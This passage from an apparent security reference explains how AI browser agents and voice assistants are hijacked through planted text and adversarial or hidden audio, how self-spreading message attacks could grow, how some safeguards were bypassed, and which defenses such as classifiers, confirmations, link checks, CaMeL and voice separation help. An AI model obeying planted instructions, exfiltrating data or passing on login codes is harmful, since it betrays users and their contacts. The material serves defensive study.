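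The attack sent messages through a logged-in user's browser, as in normal use, without breaking WhatsApp's encryption or exploiting a flaw in the app. The user's contacts received the message from someone they knew, so checking the sender's number would not have exposed the attack.

The Indian Express reports that the messages also asked the contacts to sign up for the newsletter, so the attack could have continued if the contacts used a similar agent. Zenity showed the first round of messages but not the attack moving from one person's agent to another's.

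Zenity said "there is no patch", because a browser agent is meant to read web pages and act on them. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* also described the flaws as unpatched. OpenAI told reporters that it had updated Atlas earlier in 2026 to address the issue, and that the same protections covered the browsing features in its new ChatGPT app. Both accounts could be right, since an update can block one demonstration without removing the underlying weakness. Zenity does not report retesting Atlas after the update, and OpenAI's statement did not include test results. OpenAI had already decided to retire Atlas on 9 August.

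### When would an attack spread by itself?

An attack that sends messages can spread like a disease, and the arithmetic is similar. The number of new victims that each victim produces is roughly:

contacts messaged × share of contacts with an exposed assistant × success rate

Suppose a hijacked assistant messages 50 contacts, 10% of them use an assistant with the same weakness, and the attack succeeds on 10% of those. Each victim then produces an average of 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 new victims, so the attack dies out after reaching, on average, about two victims in total, including the first.

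With 200 contacts, each victim produces two more, and the attack grows. The tenth round after the first victim would add about 1,000 victims, for a total of about 2,000. In reality, growth would eventually slow, because friends share many contacts and the attack would keep reaching people it had already reached. The turning point in this example is 100 contacts, where each victim produces one more.

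These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for messaging apps. The success rate is probably the hardest to estimate, because the recipient's assistant has to read the message, follow it and then send messages of its own. In Zenity's version the recipient also had to ask an agent to handle the newsletter, which most people would not do. An assistant that reads incoming messages by itself would remove that obstacle. Nassi and colleagues warned about this, giving the example of Apple's feature that summarizes notifications as they arrive.

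An attack that dies out can still do a lot of damage if it starts in many places. If a comment under a popular post hijacked 1,000 people's agents, and each hijacked agent led to 0.5 more on average, about 2,000 agents would be hijacked in total and would send 100,000 messages.

The formula also shows which defenses would slow an attack. If an assistant could message no more than 20 people without asking its user, the result in the second example would fall from 2 to 0.2. To get the same reduction by blocking attacks, a provider would have to cut their success rate from 10% to 1%. A limit on recipients is much simpler to build and would inconvenience few people, though it would affect someone sending wedding invitations.

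### Classifiers

Google credited its classifier with stopping the notification attacks. A classifier appeals to providers because it works without the user's involvement and they can update it on their own servers. But it has to recognize attacks designed to look harmless.

Zenity found several gaps of this kind in Atlas. One classifier judged only the part of a page visible on the screen. Another worked well in English but much less well in Hebrew. A third checked whether the user wanted to visit a sensitive site such as WhatsApp, but it ran only when the agent navigated there, so it did nothing if WhatsApp was already open. These gaps matter for public assistants, which serve people in many languages and have to judge short messages with little context.

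Tests of published defenses have been discouraging. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the developers of most of these defenses had originally reported rates near zero. The results differ largely because a developer who tries a fixed list of known attacks learns little about how a defense will hold up against an attacker who can keep trying until something works.

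A stricter classifier catches more attacks but also blocks more ordinary messages. If 100 of a million notifications contained an attack, a classifier that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else would catch 99 attacks and flag about 10,000 harmless notifications. If the assistant refused to read any flagged message, users would miss messages from their families and might turn the protection off.

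OpenAI does not expect to eliminate prompt injection and considers some attacks on AI browsers likely to be a lasting problem, Fortune reported (Nolan, 2025). A classifier can still make attacks rarer and harder to carry out, which is useful where the possible harm is small, but it is weak protection for an assistant that can open the windows in someone's home.

### Confirmation steps

A confirmation step works only if the user knows what they are agreeing to. Yair's attack succeeded because Gemini's model wrote the question, and the attacker had influenced the model. A provider could avoid this by having ordinary software write the question from the tool request. If the request is to open the bedroom window, the software would ask about the bedroom window in the user's language, and the model could not change the wording. The software would also need to accept only an answer to that question,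 for example through a button or a separate spoken exchange.

Atlas had two kinds of confirmation. Its standing instructions told the model to check with the user before sending a message, but when Zenity's planted text claimed that the user had already agreed, the model sent the messages. OpenAI also enforced a limit in Atlas's code that prevented the agent from pressing the final purchase button on Amazon. Zenity spent a couple of days trying to get past this limit and failed.

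Zenity still got the purchase through by having the hijacked agent ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order. To Amazon, the request appeared to come from a logged-in customer. OpenAI's limit covered only what its own agent could click, so to stop the order, Amazon would have had to ask the customer for confirmation in a way that another company's agent could not answer. The same problem could arise in any chat app where assistants can talk to each other.

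Confirmations also take time and attention. Someone who approves 20 harmless requests a day may soon approve another without listening. Nassi and colleagues suggest a short countdown with a cancel button for some actions, but they left it out of their risk scores because it depends on the user noticing. They also recommend that assistants report their actions and offer to undo them. This works for an opened window or a deleted meeting, but not for a leaked email.

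It would make sense for an assistant to ask for confirmation only before actions that are hard to reverse or that reach other people, and to ask more often after it has read something from a stranger. For example, it doesn't need to ask before setting a timer, but it probably does before messaging someone new right after reading a notification from an unknown sender.

### Link checks

An attacker can use a web address to steal information. In the calendar study, Gemini added the titles of the user's meetings to an address and opened it, which sent the titles to the site's owner. An attacker can also use an address to start a download or open another app.

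By Yair's second study, Gemini checked links against Google's list of safe and unsafe sites and would not open a link it did not recognize. It also seemed to reject links with extra information attached, even to safe sites, which would have stopped the theft of meeting titles.

The check relied on the site's reputation, which a site can build by being harmless for a while. In Yair's test, a site with a good reputation redirected Gemini to a Zoom link, and Gemini followed it without asking. Yair simulated the redirect on his own device. A stronger check would follow the link to its final destination before deciding, and would treat a link that opens another app as a request to use that app.

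Zenity had more trouble with Gemini in Google's Chrome browser. According to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*, the researchers could get Gemini to open a malicious address only by giving it the address in pieces to put together. So the software has to check an address just before opening it, wherever the address came from.

Strict link checks also block useful links. A new restaurant's website may not be on any list of approved sites, and many ordinary links to bookings, shared documents and parcel tracking have extra information attached. In a chat app, an assistant can show the full address without opening the link and let the user decide, but it can't display the address on a phone call.

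### Limits on tools

An assistant cannot misuse a tool it does not have. University of Washington researchers tested several AI browsers and found that those that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer.

Tools that seem harmless on their own can be a problem in combination. SecurityWeek describes another Zenity attack, on Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, that started when the user asked for a summary of recent emails. Hidden text in one of the emails took over the agent, which could read the user's Gmail. The attacker then requested a sign-in or password reset for the user's Slack and X accounts, and the agent passed on the verification codes when they arrived by email. An assistant that can read messages can often read login codes, so permission to read messages can also help an attacker get into other accounts. A provider could reduce the risk by preventing the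 assistant from seeing messages that contain codes.

Limits on an assistant also have to cover every way it can send data out. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode restricts what the assistant can do, to protect the user's data. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that a flaw in ChatGPT's preview of web page code let specially written content get around the restrictions and send out chat data. OpenAI has patched the flaw. The preview could make outside connections, though it probably did not look like a tool for sending data.

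People with Android phones can disconnect Gemini's Utilities app or withdraw the Google app's permission to read and reply to notifications. Either change blocks the route Yair used, but it also stops Gemini from reading messages to someone who is driving or cannot see the screen. Few people will find these settings, so the provider's default matters more.

Nassi and colleagues propose a more selective limit. After reading outside text, the assistant could start other agents or save memories only if the user confirmed. It could still read messages aloud, and it could turn on a light if asked in a new request. Combined requests, such as asking the assistant to read a friend's message and add the dinner to the calendar, would become less convenient.

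### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

The most thorough approach is to build the assistant so that text from strangers never reaches the part that decides what to do. OpenClaw's fix goes only partway. It moves contact names and location labels out of the message body and into a separate channel for untrusted data, so a bracket in a name can no longer make the rest of the name look like the owner's words. But the model still reads that channel and has to ignore any instructions it finds there.

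Dividing Gemini into agents was also a form of separation, but the calendar study shows why it was not enough. Each agent kept its working text private but passed its results to the central model as ordinary language. An instruction in those results could influence the central model, which could use every tool.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter design called CaMeL. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted text, but it has no tools and can only fill in values such as a date or an address. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a set of rules before each action.

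For example, a user might ask the assistant to send Ana the address in Ben's last message. The first model plans to find Ben's message, extract an address and send it to Ana. If Ben's message also contains an instruction to forward the user's photos, it may affect the second model's output, but the plan has no step for forwarding photos. Ben could still supply a false address, as he could without an assistant.

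On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, while an undefended system completed 84%. That loss seems acceptable for an assistant that can spend money or send messages. Someone also has to write the rules about which information may go where, and the user has to be asked about each case the rules do not settle.

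Some requests do not fit this design. If a user says "do whatever my landlord's message asks", the instructions are in the untrusted text, and the first model cannot plan the steps without reading it. An assistant could list the landlord's requests and let the user choose which ones to carry out, though this is slower.

Separation does not prevent every kind of deception either. A model that only reads notifications aloud can still give a false account of them, as in Yair's faked message from a trusted contact. The phone already has the sender's name or number for each notification, so the provider could have ordinary software, rather than the model, announce it. The model could also process each message without seeing the others. A stranger could still write something misleading, but Gemini would read it out under the stranger's own name or number.

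## Can a sound take over a voice assistant?

In laboratory tests, researchers have used altered recordings and hidden voices to make voice models search the web, download files and email a user's calendar to someone else. But some of these methods require a copy of the model, and others require the attacker to be near the phone. There appears to be no public record of a criminal using such a method against an ordinary user.

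These attacks use *adversarial audio*, which is sound altered so that a model takes from it something a human listener does not hear.

### What a person hears and what a model takes in

The limits of human hearing differ from those of a speech model, and an attacker can exploit the difference. A microphone measures air pressure, and a speech model typically works from 16,000 of these measurements for each second of sound. People do not hear individual measurements, and they miss very high frequencies, faint sounds underneath louder ones and small changes in the echo of a room. They also tend to follow one speaker at a time, so they may notice a second voice without taking in what it is telling the phone to do.

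In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) searched for short bursts of noise that would make Alibaba's open model Qwen2-Audio write out a chosen command as if someone had spoken it. A two-second burst consists of 32,000 measurements of the sound wave. Anyone who has the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, can calculate whether raising or lowering each measurement would make the chosen output more likely. The researchers moved all the measurements slightly in the right direction and repeated this thousands of times.

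Each change is tiny, but the effects add up inside the model. In the strictest tests, no measurement could exceed 1% of the maximum amplitude. The noise still produced exactly the chosen text in every trial, ten for each of 12 combinations of command, length and loudness. The noise was the only input in these trials, which made the attack easier because it did not have to compete with a user's voice.

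### From hidden commands to hijacked conversations

In 2017 the DolphinAttack researchers played commands at frequencies above human hearing, and imperfections in the phone's microphone turned them back into signals that a voice assistant could recognize. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, used commands that sounded like noise to people. A later attack from the University of Texas at San Antonio, called NUIT, could reach a phone through the soundtrack of an online video.

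Those attacks had to make a speech recognizer transcribe a command the assistant already knew. With a speech-to-speech model, an attacker can target the reply instead. Chen and colleagues altered recordings so that the model would begin its answer with words the attacker chose, such as an agreement to send the user's calendar to a certain address. Because a language model continues from what it has already written, an answer beginning with that agreement is likely to go on to request the tool that sends the calendar.

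The effect can outlast the sound, because the model receives a planted sentence again, as part of the conversation, with each new message. Among other things, Chen and colleagues tried to make a model announce that it would use a different persona from then on.

An assistant with tools can act on a misheard command. *From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) converted written tests of tool use into speech, with different speakers and background noise. On one set of tests, models did only 1.8 to 4.8 percentage points worse with speech than with text, and most of the extra failures came from misunderstood details in the request. This accuracy helps users, but it also means a hidden command has a good chance of triggering the intended tool.

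A malicious instruction works less well when it is read aloud than when it is written. In an experiment in *Render Before Reading* (2026), a speech program converted untrusted text into sound before a model processed it. The share of successful injections fell from 27.3% to 1.3% on OpenAI's GPT-Audio mini and from 50.5% to 15.8% on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni plus. The trusted instructions stayed in writing, which may have helped the models tell them apart from the untrusted content. On a phone call, the user's request and everything else in the room arrive as sound, so the assistant can't use this difference to separate them.

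A pipeline that transcribes speech first can also be attacked. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes a tampered speech model that adds a harmful instruction to the transcript whenever one particular person speaks. The researchers targeted the actor Judi Dench, using two minutes of her real speech. They passed the transcripts to four ordinary agents in a simulated bank, and all four made harmful transfers. The attacker needs no access to the victim's calls but has to get the tampered model into the assistant, so this threat mainly concerns providers that use third-party speech software.

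### AudioHijack and recordings that carry an instruction

In AudioHijack, an attack by Chen and colleagues, the attacker has the model's weights and can alter a recording, but cannot see or change what the user asks about it. For example, the user might ask an assistant to summarize a podcast or a forwarded voice note. In an online meeting with an AI note-taker, the attacker could be one of the participants.

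Because the attacker does not know the user's request, Chen and colleagues optimized each recording with 100 sample requests and tested it on 100 others. On Mistral's small Voxtral model, recordings optimized for a single request succeeded in only 18% to 65% of tests with other requests, depending on the attacker's aim. Recordings optimized with many requests succeeded more than 77% of the time for every aim.

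They also adjusted the recordings to draw the model's *attention*, the weight it gives each part of the input when it writes the next piece of output. The model gave more weight to the recording in successful attacks and more to the user's request in failed ones.

Across 13 openly available models, average success ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on what the attacker wanted. Only three of the models could use tools, and both the highest and lowest averages came from attacks on them. Triggering a web search succeeded most often, at 96%, and a two-step attack that listed the user's calendar and then emailed it succeeded least often, at 79%. For aims that did not involve tools, such as making the model refuse a request, spread a false claim or give out a scam link, the averages were between 84% and 94%.

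SpeechGPT was the exception, with attack success rates of only 15% to 42%. It represents sound with a fixed list of 1,000 units, while two similar models have more than 16,000. Chen and colleagues think the short list leaves less room for fine changes. A provider could use coarser units, but the model would lose detail in ordinary speech.

With ten seconds of sound, attacks on the small Voxtral model succeeded at least 75% of the time for every aim, so a short voice note would be enough. When Chen and colleagues altered only 15 seconds of a clip, success fell from 97% for a one-minute clip to 58% for a ten-minute one, but altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised it to 89%. Preparing a clip took half an hour to two hours on two specialized processors.

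Chen and colleagues describe the altered sound as imperceptible, but they did not test it on listeners. They shaped the disturbance to resemble a room's echo and measured sound quality with software. The original sound was roughly 800 times as powerful as the disturbance. However, they compared each altered recording with a version that already had an echo, so the echo did not count as a disturbance. A listener might notice that a podcast seemed to come from a tiled room, but would probably not suspect an attack.

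Chen and colleagues also tried the recordings on three commercial voice agents, one from Microsoft and two from Mistral, through the companies' official developer interfaces. Attempts to trigger a tool succeeded 58% of the time on Microsoft's agent and 65% and 41% of the time on Mistral's. Across all aims, success rates ranged from 14% to 98%. The researchers used only recordings that had already worked on a local model, so these figures measure how well a successful attack carries over, not how often a new one would work.

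The Microsoft agent and one of the Mistral agents were closely related to the models used to make the recordings. The other Mistral agent had the same audio component but a different, larger language model, and the attack was weaker on it. Chen and colleagues reported the problem to both companies. They found that attacks carry over poorly between unrelated models.

### Why compression was supposed to protect calls and voice notes

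Messaging apps and internet calls use a *codec*, software that compresses sound for sending and rebuilds it at the other end. Opus is the usual codec for voice notes and is common in internet calls. It saves data by discarding parts of the sound that listeners would barely miss.

This seemed good for security, because an attack that makes tiny changes to a recording tends to put some of them in high frequencies and other places where people do not notice them, and a codec throws away much of the same material. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, lists compression among the defenses studied for speech recognizers. When Sadasivan and colleagues tried compression against their own noise, the attack almost completely failed.

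But a codec has to keep most of the sound that makes speech understandable. Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026), in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, put the disturbance in that part of the sound. They used a *neural codec*, a trained program that converts sound into a compact set of numbers and back, and altered those numbers instead of the recording. Because the codec can only turn the numbers back into the kind of sound it was built to preserve, the changes mostly land in frequencies that other codecs keep too. In their analysis, 88.4% of the disturbance's energy was below 4 kilohertz, where much of the information in speech lies, compared with 70.1% for the older method.

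They also ran the sound through Opus at different compression levels while preparing the attack. Without this step, the attack's success rate on one set of music recordings fell to zero under heavy Opus compression.

Roh and colleagues tested three open models in three settings, and the attack succeeded in an average of 85.5% of attempts at moderate compression. In a comparison on one of the models with 50 recordings of bank customers, the new attack succeeded in 80% to 88% of attempts and the older one in no more than 26%, even though both had the same preparation against compression and a similar amount of disturbance.

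The attack also survived MP3 compression, even though Roh and colleagues had not used MP3 in preparing it. AAC, another common codec, reduced success with the bank recordings to 2% or less on two of the models, but the attack still worked 54% to 66% of the time on the third. Attacks using music survived AAC better than those using speech. An assistant that re-encoded every recording in AAC might block many of these particular attacks, but an attacker could include AAC when preparing new ones.

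Heavier compression stops more attacks. At 16 kilobits per second, a very low data rate for Opus, the attack success rate on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni fell from 82% to 36% for the bank recordings and from 100% to 29% for one of the music tests. Voice notes and calls tend to use lower data rates than music, so the results at moderate compression probably overstate the danger to them. But an attack that works a third of the time is still serious if the attacker can try again.

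The disturbance in this study was much louder than in AudioHijack. In the direct comparison, the original sound was only about four times as powerful as the disturbance. The speech remained easy to understand by a software measure, but a listener could well notice something wrong with it.

That may not matter in Roh and colleagues' settings, where no one needs to listen. A caller tries to trick a bank's voice agent, a job applicant tries to get a favorable result from an automated interviewer, and a musician tries to get past a streaming service's checks. Each is a user attacking the company that runs the service. In this reference's terms, the first two attacks are closer to jailbreaks than to prompt injection.

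Roh and colleagues also measured success narrowly, counting an attack as successful if the model's output contained a sentence they had written in advance. This can show that an attacker can force a model to approve a transfer, but not that the attacker can extract a PIN they don't already know. The test did not involve moving any money.

Some assistants, such as 1-800-ChatGPT, can be reached over an ordinary phone line. Traditional lines carry roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz, so they would remove part of Roh and colleagues' disturbance, which had about 42% of its energy below 400 hertz. Roh and colleagues tested Opus, MP3 and AAC, but not the older telephone codecs. An attacker could also design a disturbance to survive those codecs, though the narrower frequency range would leave less room to hide it.

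### A second voice near the phone

Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows nothing about the model's internals and can only play sound near the device. The sound overlaps with the user's speech, and the attacker cannot choose what the user says or time the sound perfectly.

The ten methods tested were of three kinds. Some used frequencies people cannot hear. Others distorted a spoken command until it resembled noise. The rest left the command audible but made it hard for the user to follow, by speeding it up or using a dialect or foreign language. Liu and colleagues made the hidden speech louder where they thought people would not recognize it, and added an opening phrase that made the command sound like an update to the task.

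They mixed these sounds with ordinary requests to create 2,160 test recordings, and tried them on 11 models that could call simulated tools. The average attack success rate was 49.4%. It was highest for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 69.1%, and lowest for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, at 27.0%.

Flash-Lite had the lowest score, but this did not mean it was secure, because a model that often fails to follow its user will often fail to follow an intruder too. With no attack, it carried out only 42% of ordinary requests correctly, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. Better hearing seems to increase the risk, because a model that can understand a user on a noisy street can also more easily understand a command that the user has missed.

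The user would often notice that something had gone wrong, because the models carried out an average of 76% of users' requests without an attack and 25% during one. Someone who asked for the weather and got no forecast might repeat the question or look at the screen, but by then the assistant could already have sent a message.

Liu and colleagues also played the sounds through the air. With the attacker's speaker half a metre away and pointing straight at the device, the average success rate was 69%, and it fell to 28% when they moved the speaker to the side. Foreign-language commands worked in 10 of 12 tests at distances of two to five metres, but these were individual cases, too few to estimate a rate.

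Finally, the researchers tested a Doubao phone, a handset built around an AI assistant from the Chinese company ByteDance. Twenty volunteers from their own laboratory asked the assistant to check the weather and plan a route while the researchers played hidden commands. The inaudible commands worked about 60% of the time, and the volunteers rarely noticed them. When the commands were hidden using dialects or similar methods, people often noticed a voice but did not understand the command.

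In one demonstration in a noisy office, the phone started sharing the user's live location and sent the link to the attacker by SMS. This is stronger evidence than the tests with simulated tools because a commercial device carried out a real action. But the volunteers were all between 20 and 40 and belonged to the researchers' laboratory, and the inaudible sounds required special equipment. Liu and colleagues reported the problem to the Doubao and Qwen teams, but do not claim that either has fixed it.

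### How close are these tests to a real attack?

The studies make different assumptions, which matter more than the differences between their success rates.

| | Chen and colleagues | Roh and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker knows | The model's weights | The model's weights | Nothing about the inside of the model |
| How the sound arrives | As a digital recording | As a compressed digital recording | Mixed digitally, with some tests through the air |
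| What counts as success | The chosen behavior or a correct tool call | The chosen sentence in the output | The model follows the hidden command |
| Main result | 79% to 96% on 13 models | 85.5% on average on three models | 49.4% on average on 11 models |

None of these attacks has all the advantages. AudioHijack is probably hard to notice, but it requires the model's weights, and its tests covered neither playback through the air nor compression for delivery. Roh and colleagues' attack survives compression but is louder, and recordings made for one model did not work on the other two. Liu and colleagues' attack works without the weights, but someone has to get a speaker close to the victim.

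OpenAI and Google do not publish the weights of the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which makes the first two attacks harder. Services built on openly available models or their close relatives are more exposed. If a small company uses a published voice model on its customer line, an attacker can download an exact copy and practice on it.

An attacker who could play a sound through the air would be able to reach many people at once, for example with a video that plays near their phones. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that adversarial noise can affect Qwen2-Audio this way. They designed the noise to withstand changes in timing, background sound and distortion from the microphone. But they had access to the model's weights, and they acknowledged that their tests did not include a real wake-word detector or a password check before a payment.

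The tools were mostly simulated too. In Liu and colleagues' main experiment, software recorded which tools the model tried to use, and they caution that a real product might not carry out the same high-risk action. A phone may have to be unlocked first, and a payment app may ask for a fingerprint. An attacker could do much less with 1-800-ChatGPT than with a Doubao phone, since OpenAI describes it as a service for conversation. The attacker could mainly distort an answer or have the assistant read out something false.

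The public AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, includes an entry on hidden sounds, *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026). The entry describes a laboratory demonstration, not an attack on the public.

Attacks using hidden text have a longer record than attacks using sound. Microsoft security researchers found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies that used "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant favorable instructions in assistants' memories. The companies were doing this for advertising, with freely available tools. Text is much easier to hide than sound and works on more assistants, so attackers currently have little reason to prefer sound. That could change as voice agents gain access to money and messages. Some sound attacks could also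 go unrecorded, because a victim who heard nothing would have little to report.

### Separating and comparing voices

Liu and colleagues' defense checks whether one speaker gives all the instructions. It first separates the recording into a main voice and whatever is left. If the remainder is loud enough, the defense compares the two voices. If they seem to belong to different people, it transcribes the second voice and checks whether it contains meaningful words. The assistant blocks the request only if all three checks indicate an attack.

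The defense detected up to 96% of attacks, depending on the method. This table shows the attacks' average success across the 11 models with and without the defense.

| Type of hidden command | Without the defense | With the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Very high frequency | 70.6% | 2.3% |
| Ultrasonic (DolphinAttack) | 81.6% | 34.0% |
| Foreign language | 72.4% | 29.0% |
| Dialect | 56.2% | 18.8% |
| Speeded-up speech | 42.3% | 20.4% |

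These are large reductions, but if the attempts were independent, an attacker who tried a foreign-language command three times would still have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

Background conversations cause false alarms. The software wrongly flagged none of 200 harmless requests recorded with the noise of a public station, and one of 200 with street traffic. In a cafeteria it flagged 14%, and in a small meeting room with several people talking it flagged 35%. Phone assistants would often have this problem, because people call from homes where others are talking.

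Blocking a second voice would prevent some legitimate uses of the assistant. A person may hold the phone out so that a friend can add to a question, or ask the assistant to translate for a shopkeeper.

An attacker can also avoid the comparison. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less reliable if the attacker replays the user's own voice or makes a good clone of it. AudioHijack would probably also get past it, because the disturbance is part of the recording and there is no second speaker to detect. Voice separation therefore defends against someone talking near the phone, but not against adversarial audio in general.

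### Warnings and checks inside the model

Providers can also add a written warning to the model's standing instructions. Chen and colleagues gave the small Voxtral model a description of the attack with examples of normal and hijacked replies. The attack's success rate fell by less than seven percentage points for most goals, but it fell further when the goal was a false refusal or a scam link. Liu and colleagues tested two kinds of written warning on another model, and both helped less than separating the voices. A warning still leaves the model without a separate track for the user's voice.

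A second approach asks the model to compare its answer with the user's request and report anything that does not fit. In Chen and colleagues' tests, this caught only 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal answers. It worked better when the result was obviously malicious. It almost always missed attacks that made the model answer that it could not hear the recording, because that looked like a reasonable reply.

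Chen and colleagues also tried to detect attacks by distorting each recording and looking for a large change in the model's output. They expected a precise attack to break more easily than ordinary speech. With several kinds of distortion, including filtering and resampling, the method did only slightly better than guessing.

The most accurate check looked for the pattern AudioHijack leaves when it draws the model's attention away from the user's request. A detector trained on this pattern found 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. When Chen and colleagues weakened the attack's pull on the model's attention to avoid detection, the detector found only 69% of attacks, and the attack's success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points.

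Avoiding detection therefore makes the attack only slightly less successful. The check also requires access to the inside of the model, so OpenAI or Google could use it on their own systems, but a company that rents a model through the internet usually could not.

### Confirming outside the voice channel

Even if a provider cannot reliably detect hidden commands, it can stop the assistant from acting on one without the user's confirmation. The small Voxtral model often asked the user to confirm before sending an email, and the attack that emailed the user's calendar succeeded 59% of the time on it, compared with 83% and 95% on the other two models. No software rule required Voxtral to ask, and in many trials it did not.

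Liu and colleagues suggest asking the user whether they really gave a suspicious command. But if the assistant asks aloud, the user may not hear the real question, as in the attack that muted Gemini's question. The attacker who played the command can also play the word "yes", and would not need to interrupt because the assistant is already listening for a reply.

A button on the phone's screen avoids both problems if ordinary software writes the text beside it. Someone who sends a voice note on WhatsApp could get a written message describing the action, with a button to approve it. A sound played near the phone cannot press the button. An agent that can operate the screen must not be able to press it either, so the phone's own software would have to accept only a physical touch.

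A caller on an old phone has no such screen. The assistant could ask them to press a number on the keypad, but some phone systems send key presses as tones in the same stream as the voice, so an attacker could play those tones. To prevent this, the phone company would need to send the key press separately as data. For callers with an account, the provider could send the question to an app instead.

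Each of these steps makes talking to the assistant less convenient. A driver should not have to look at a screen, and a blind person may need the phone to read the question aloud before they touch the button. If the assistant asks only before risky actions, most requests can be handled entirely by voice, but a driver who wants to send a message might have to wait until the car stops.

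## Why is a live voice conversation harder to moderate than a typed one?

People hear a spoken answer while the assistant is still producing it, so the provider has little time to check it and cannot take it back. *Moderating* a conversation means checking requests and answers against the provider's rules and stepping in when something breaks them. The attacker here is the user, who may be trying to get instructions for hurting someone or to make the assistant say something abusive.

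### Checking an answer before anyone hears it

Typed answers leave time for a check, and an app can remove them after they appear, but it can't take back a sentence someone has heard. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two settings for text from OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud service. By default, Microsoft holds back each chunk of text until it passes a content filter. In the other setting, the text appears at once and the filter runs afterwards, which is faster but means the developer's app must be able to remove text that the reader may already have seen.

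Holding back speech to check it causes a silence, and people notice silences quickly. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes OpenAI's aim of replying in under a second with GPT-Live, the voice system it released in July 2026. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* puts the comfortable limit for live conversation at 500 milliseconds. It reports that GPT-Realtime-2, an OpenAI voice model for developers, took between 1.12 and 2.33 seconds to produce sound, depending on how much it reasoned first, which is over the limit even without an added safety check.

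Checking a spoken request can use up much of the time available. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) estimates that transcribing a request takes 180 to 220 milliseconds and checking the text takes 50 to 100 more. At worst, the two steps take 320 milliseconds, nearly two thirds of a 500-millisecond allowance.

Developers can avoid the wait by checking the answer while the assistant speaks. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, a guide for developers, describes software that checks the transcript of the assistant's answer every 100 characters, or about every seven seconds at an ordinary speaking pace. The model generates words faster than the voice speaks them, so OpenAI says the check often cuts off an unsafe answer before the user hears it, though it gives no figure. Checking every 500 characters would mean about one check per half minute of speech.

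On a phone line, the caller may hear the audio some time after the model generates it, which gives the moderation check a little longer. OpenAI's *Realtime agents guide* advises developers to track how much of the answer has played, so that the conversation record matches what the caller heard before an interruption.

A live voice conversation is harder to moderate because the model can start answering before the transcript of the user's request arrives. The software described in the *Realtime agents guide* also supports automatic checks only on the assistant's side of the conversation. Developers can turn off automatic replies and inspect each request first, but this delays every reply.

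### When both sides can talk at once

Older voice systems waited for the user to finish before replying, which gave the provider a complete request to check. GPT-Live can listen and speak at the same time, so it may say "mm hmm" while the user is talking or continue its answer while the user interrupts.

Parts of OpenAI's safety systems still need separate messages from the user and the assistant. Uberti and Malkani explain that a server therefore divides the overlapping speech into messages. The words, timing and speaker of the newest message can change as more speech arrives. Someone might say "How do I kill", pause, and then add "the weeds in my drive". A check during the pause may misjudge the question, but a check that waits for the rest may come after the assistant has begun to reply.

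According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the system checks both sides of the conversation as it happens. If it detects possibly unsafe content, it can steer or interrupt the answer, play a spoken safety message, show sources of support in text, or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation. A caller on an ordinary telephone would not see the text.

OpenAI says real conversations are often more ambiguous than scripted tests and include persistent attempts to steer the model. It tested GPT-Live on recordings that users had agreed to share, choosing cases its older voice models had handled badly. The new models generally did as well or better. The paid version scored lower on discouraging emotional reliance, 0.82 against 0.88, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because OpenAI chose hard cases, the scores do not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use.

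In September 2026, OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to other developers, with support for phone calls (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). OpenAI leaves some of the moderation to these developers, whose applications must run their own checks, block any affected actions and send the model corrections. The voice software company LiveKit notes that an app can stop playing the sound, but the model keeps generating speech until it stops on its own.

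### A comparison of ten models

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten openly available models with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests read aloud by a speech program. It measured the attack success rate, the share of harmless requests refused, and the delay.

Without added defenses, the models complied with 7% of harmful requests stated plainly. Placing the request inside a story raised this to 38%. The most successful attack varied the sound of the voice across up to 20 attempts and worked for 46% of requests.

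The 46% is lower than the roughly 77% expected if each of the twenty attempts had an independent 7% chance of success. The models therefore seem to refuse some requests however the speaker sounds, and to be inconsistent about others.

The repeated attack took about 75 seconds per request, including preparing the recordings, compared with 12 seconds for the story attack and three for a plain request. Feng and colleagues therefore consider the story attack the more practical threat. A provider may also notice a caller who makes nearly the same request 20 times, while the story attack needs only one attempt.

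Feng and colleagues then tested two defenses, a written warning in the model's standing instructions and Ranjan and colleagues' VoiceSHIELD, a filter that analyzes the audio of a request before the model receives it.

| | No added defense | Filter | Written warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests that succeeded | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Story attack | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
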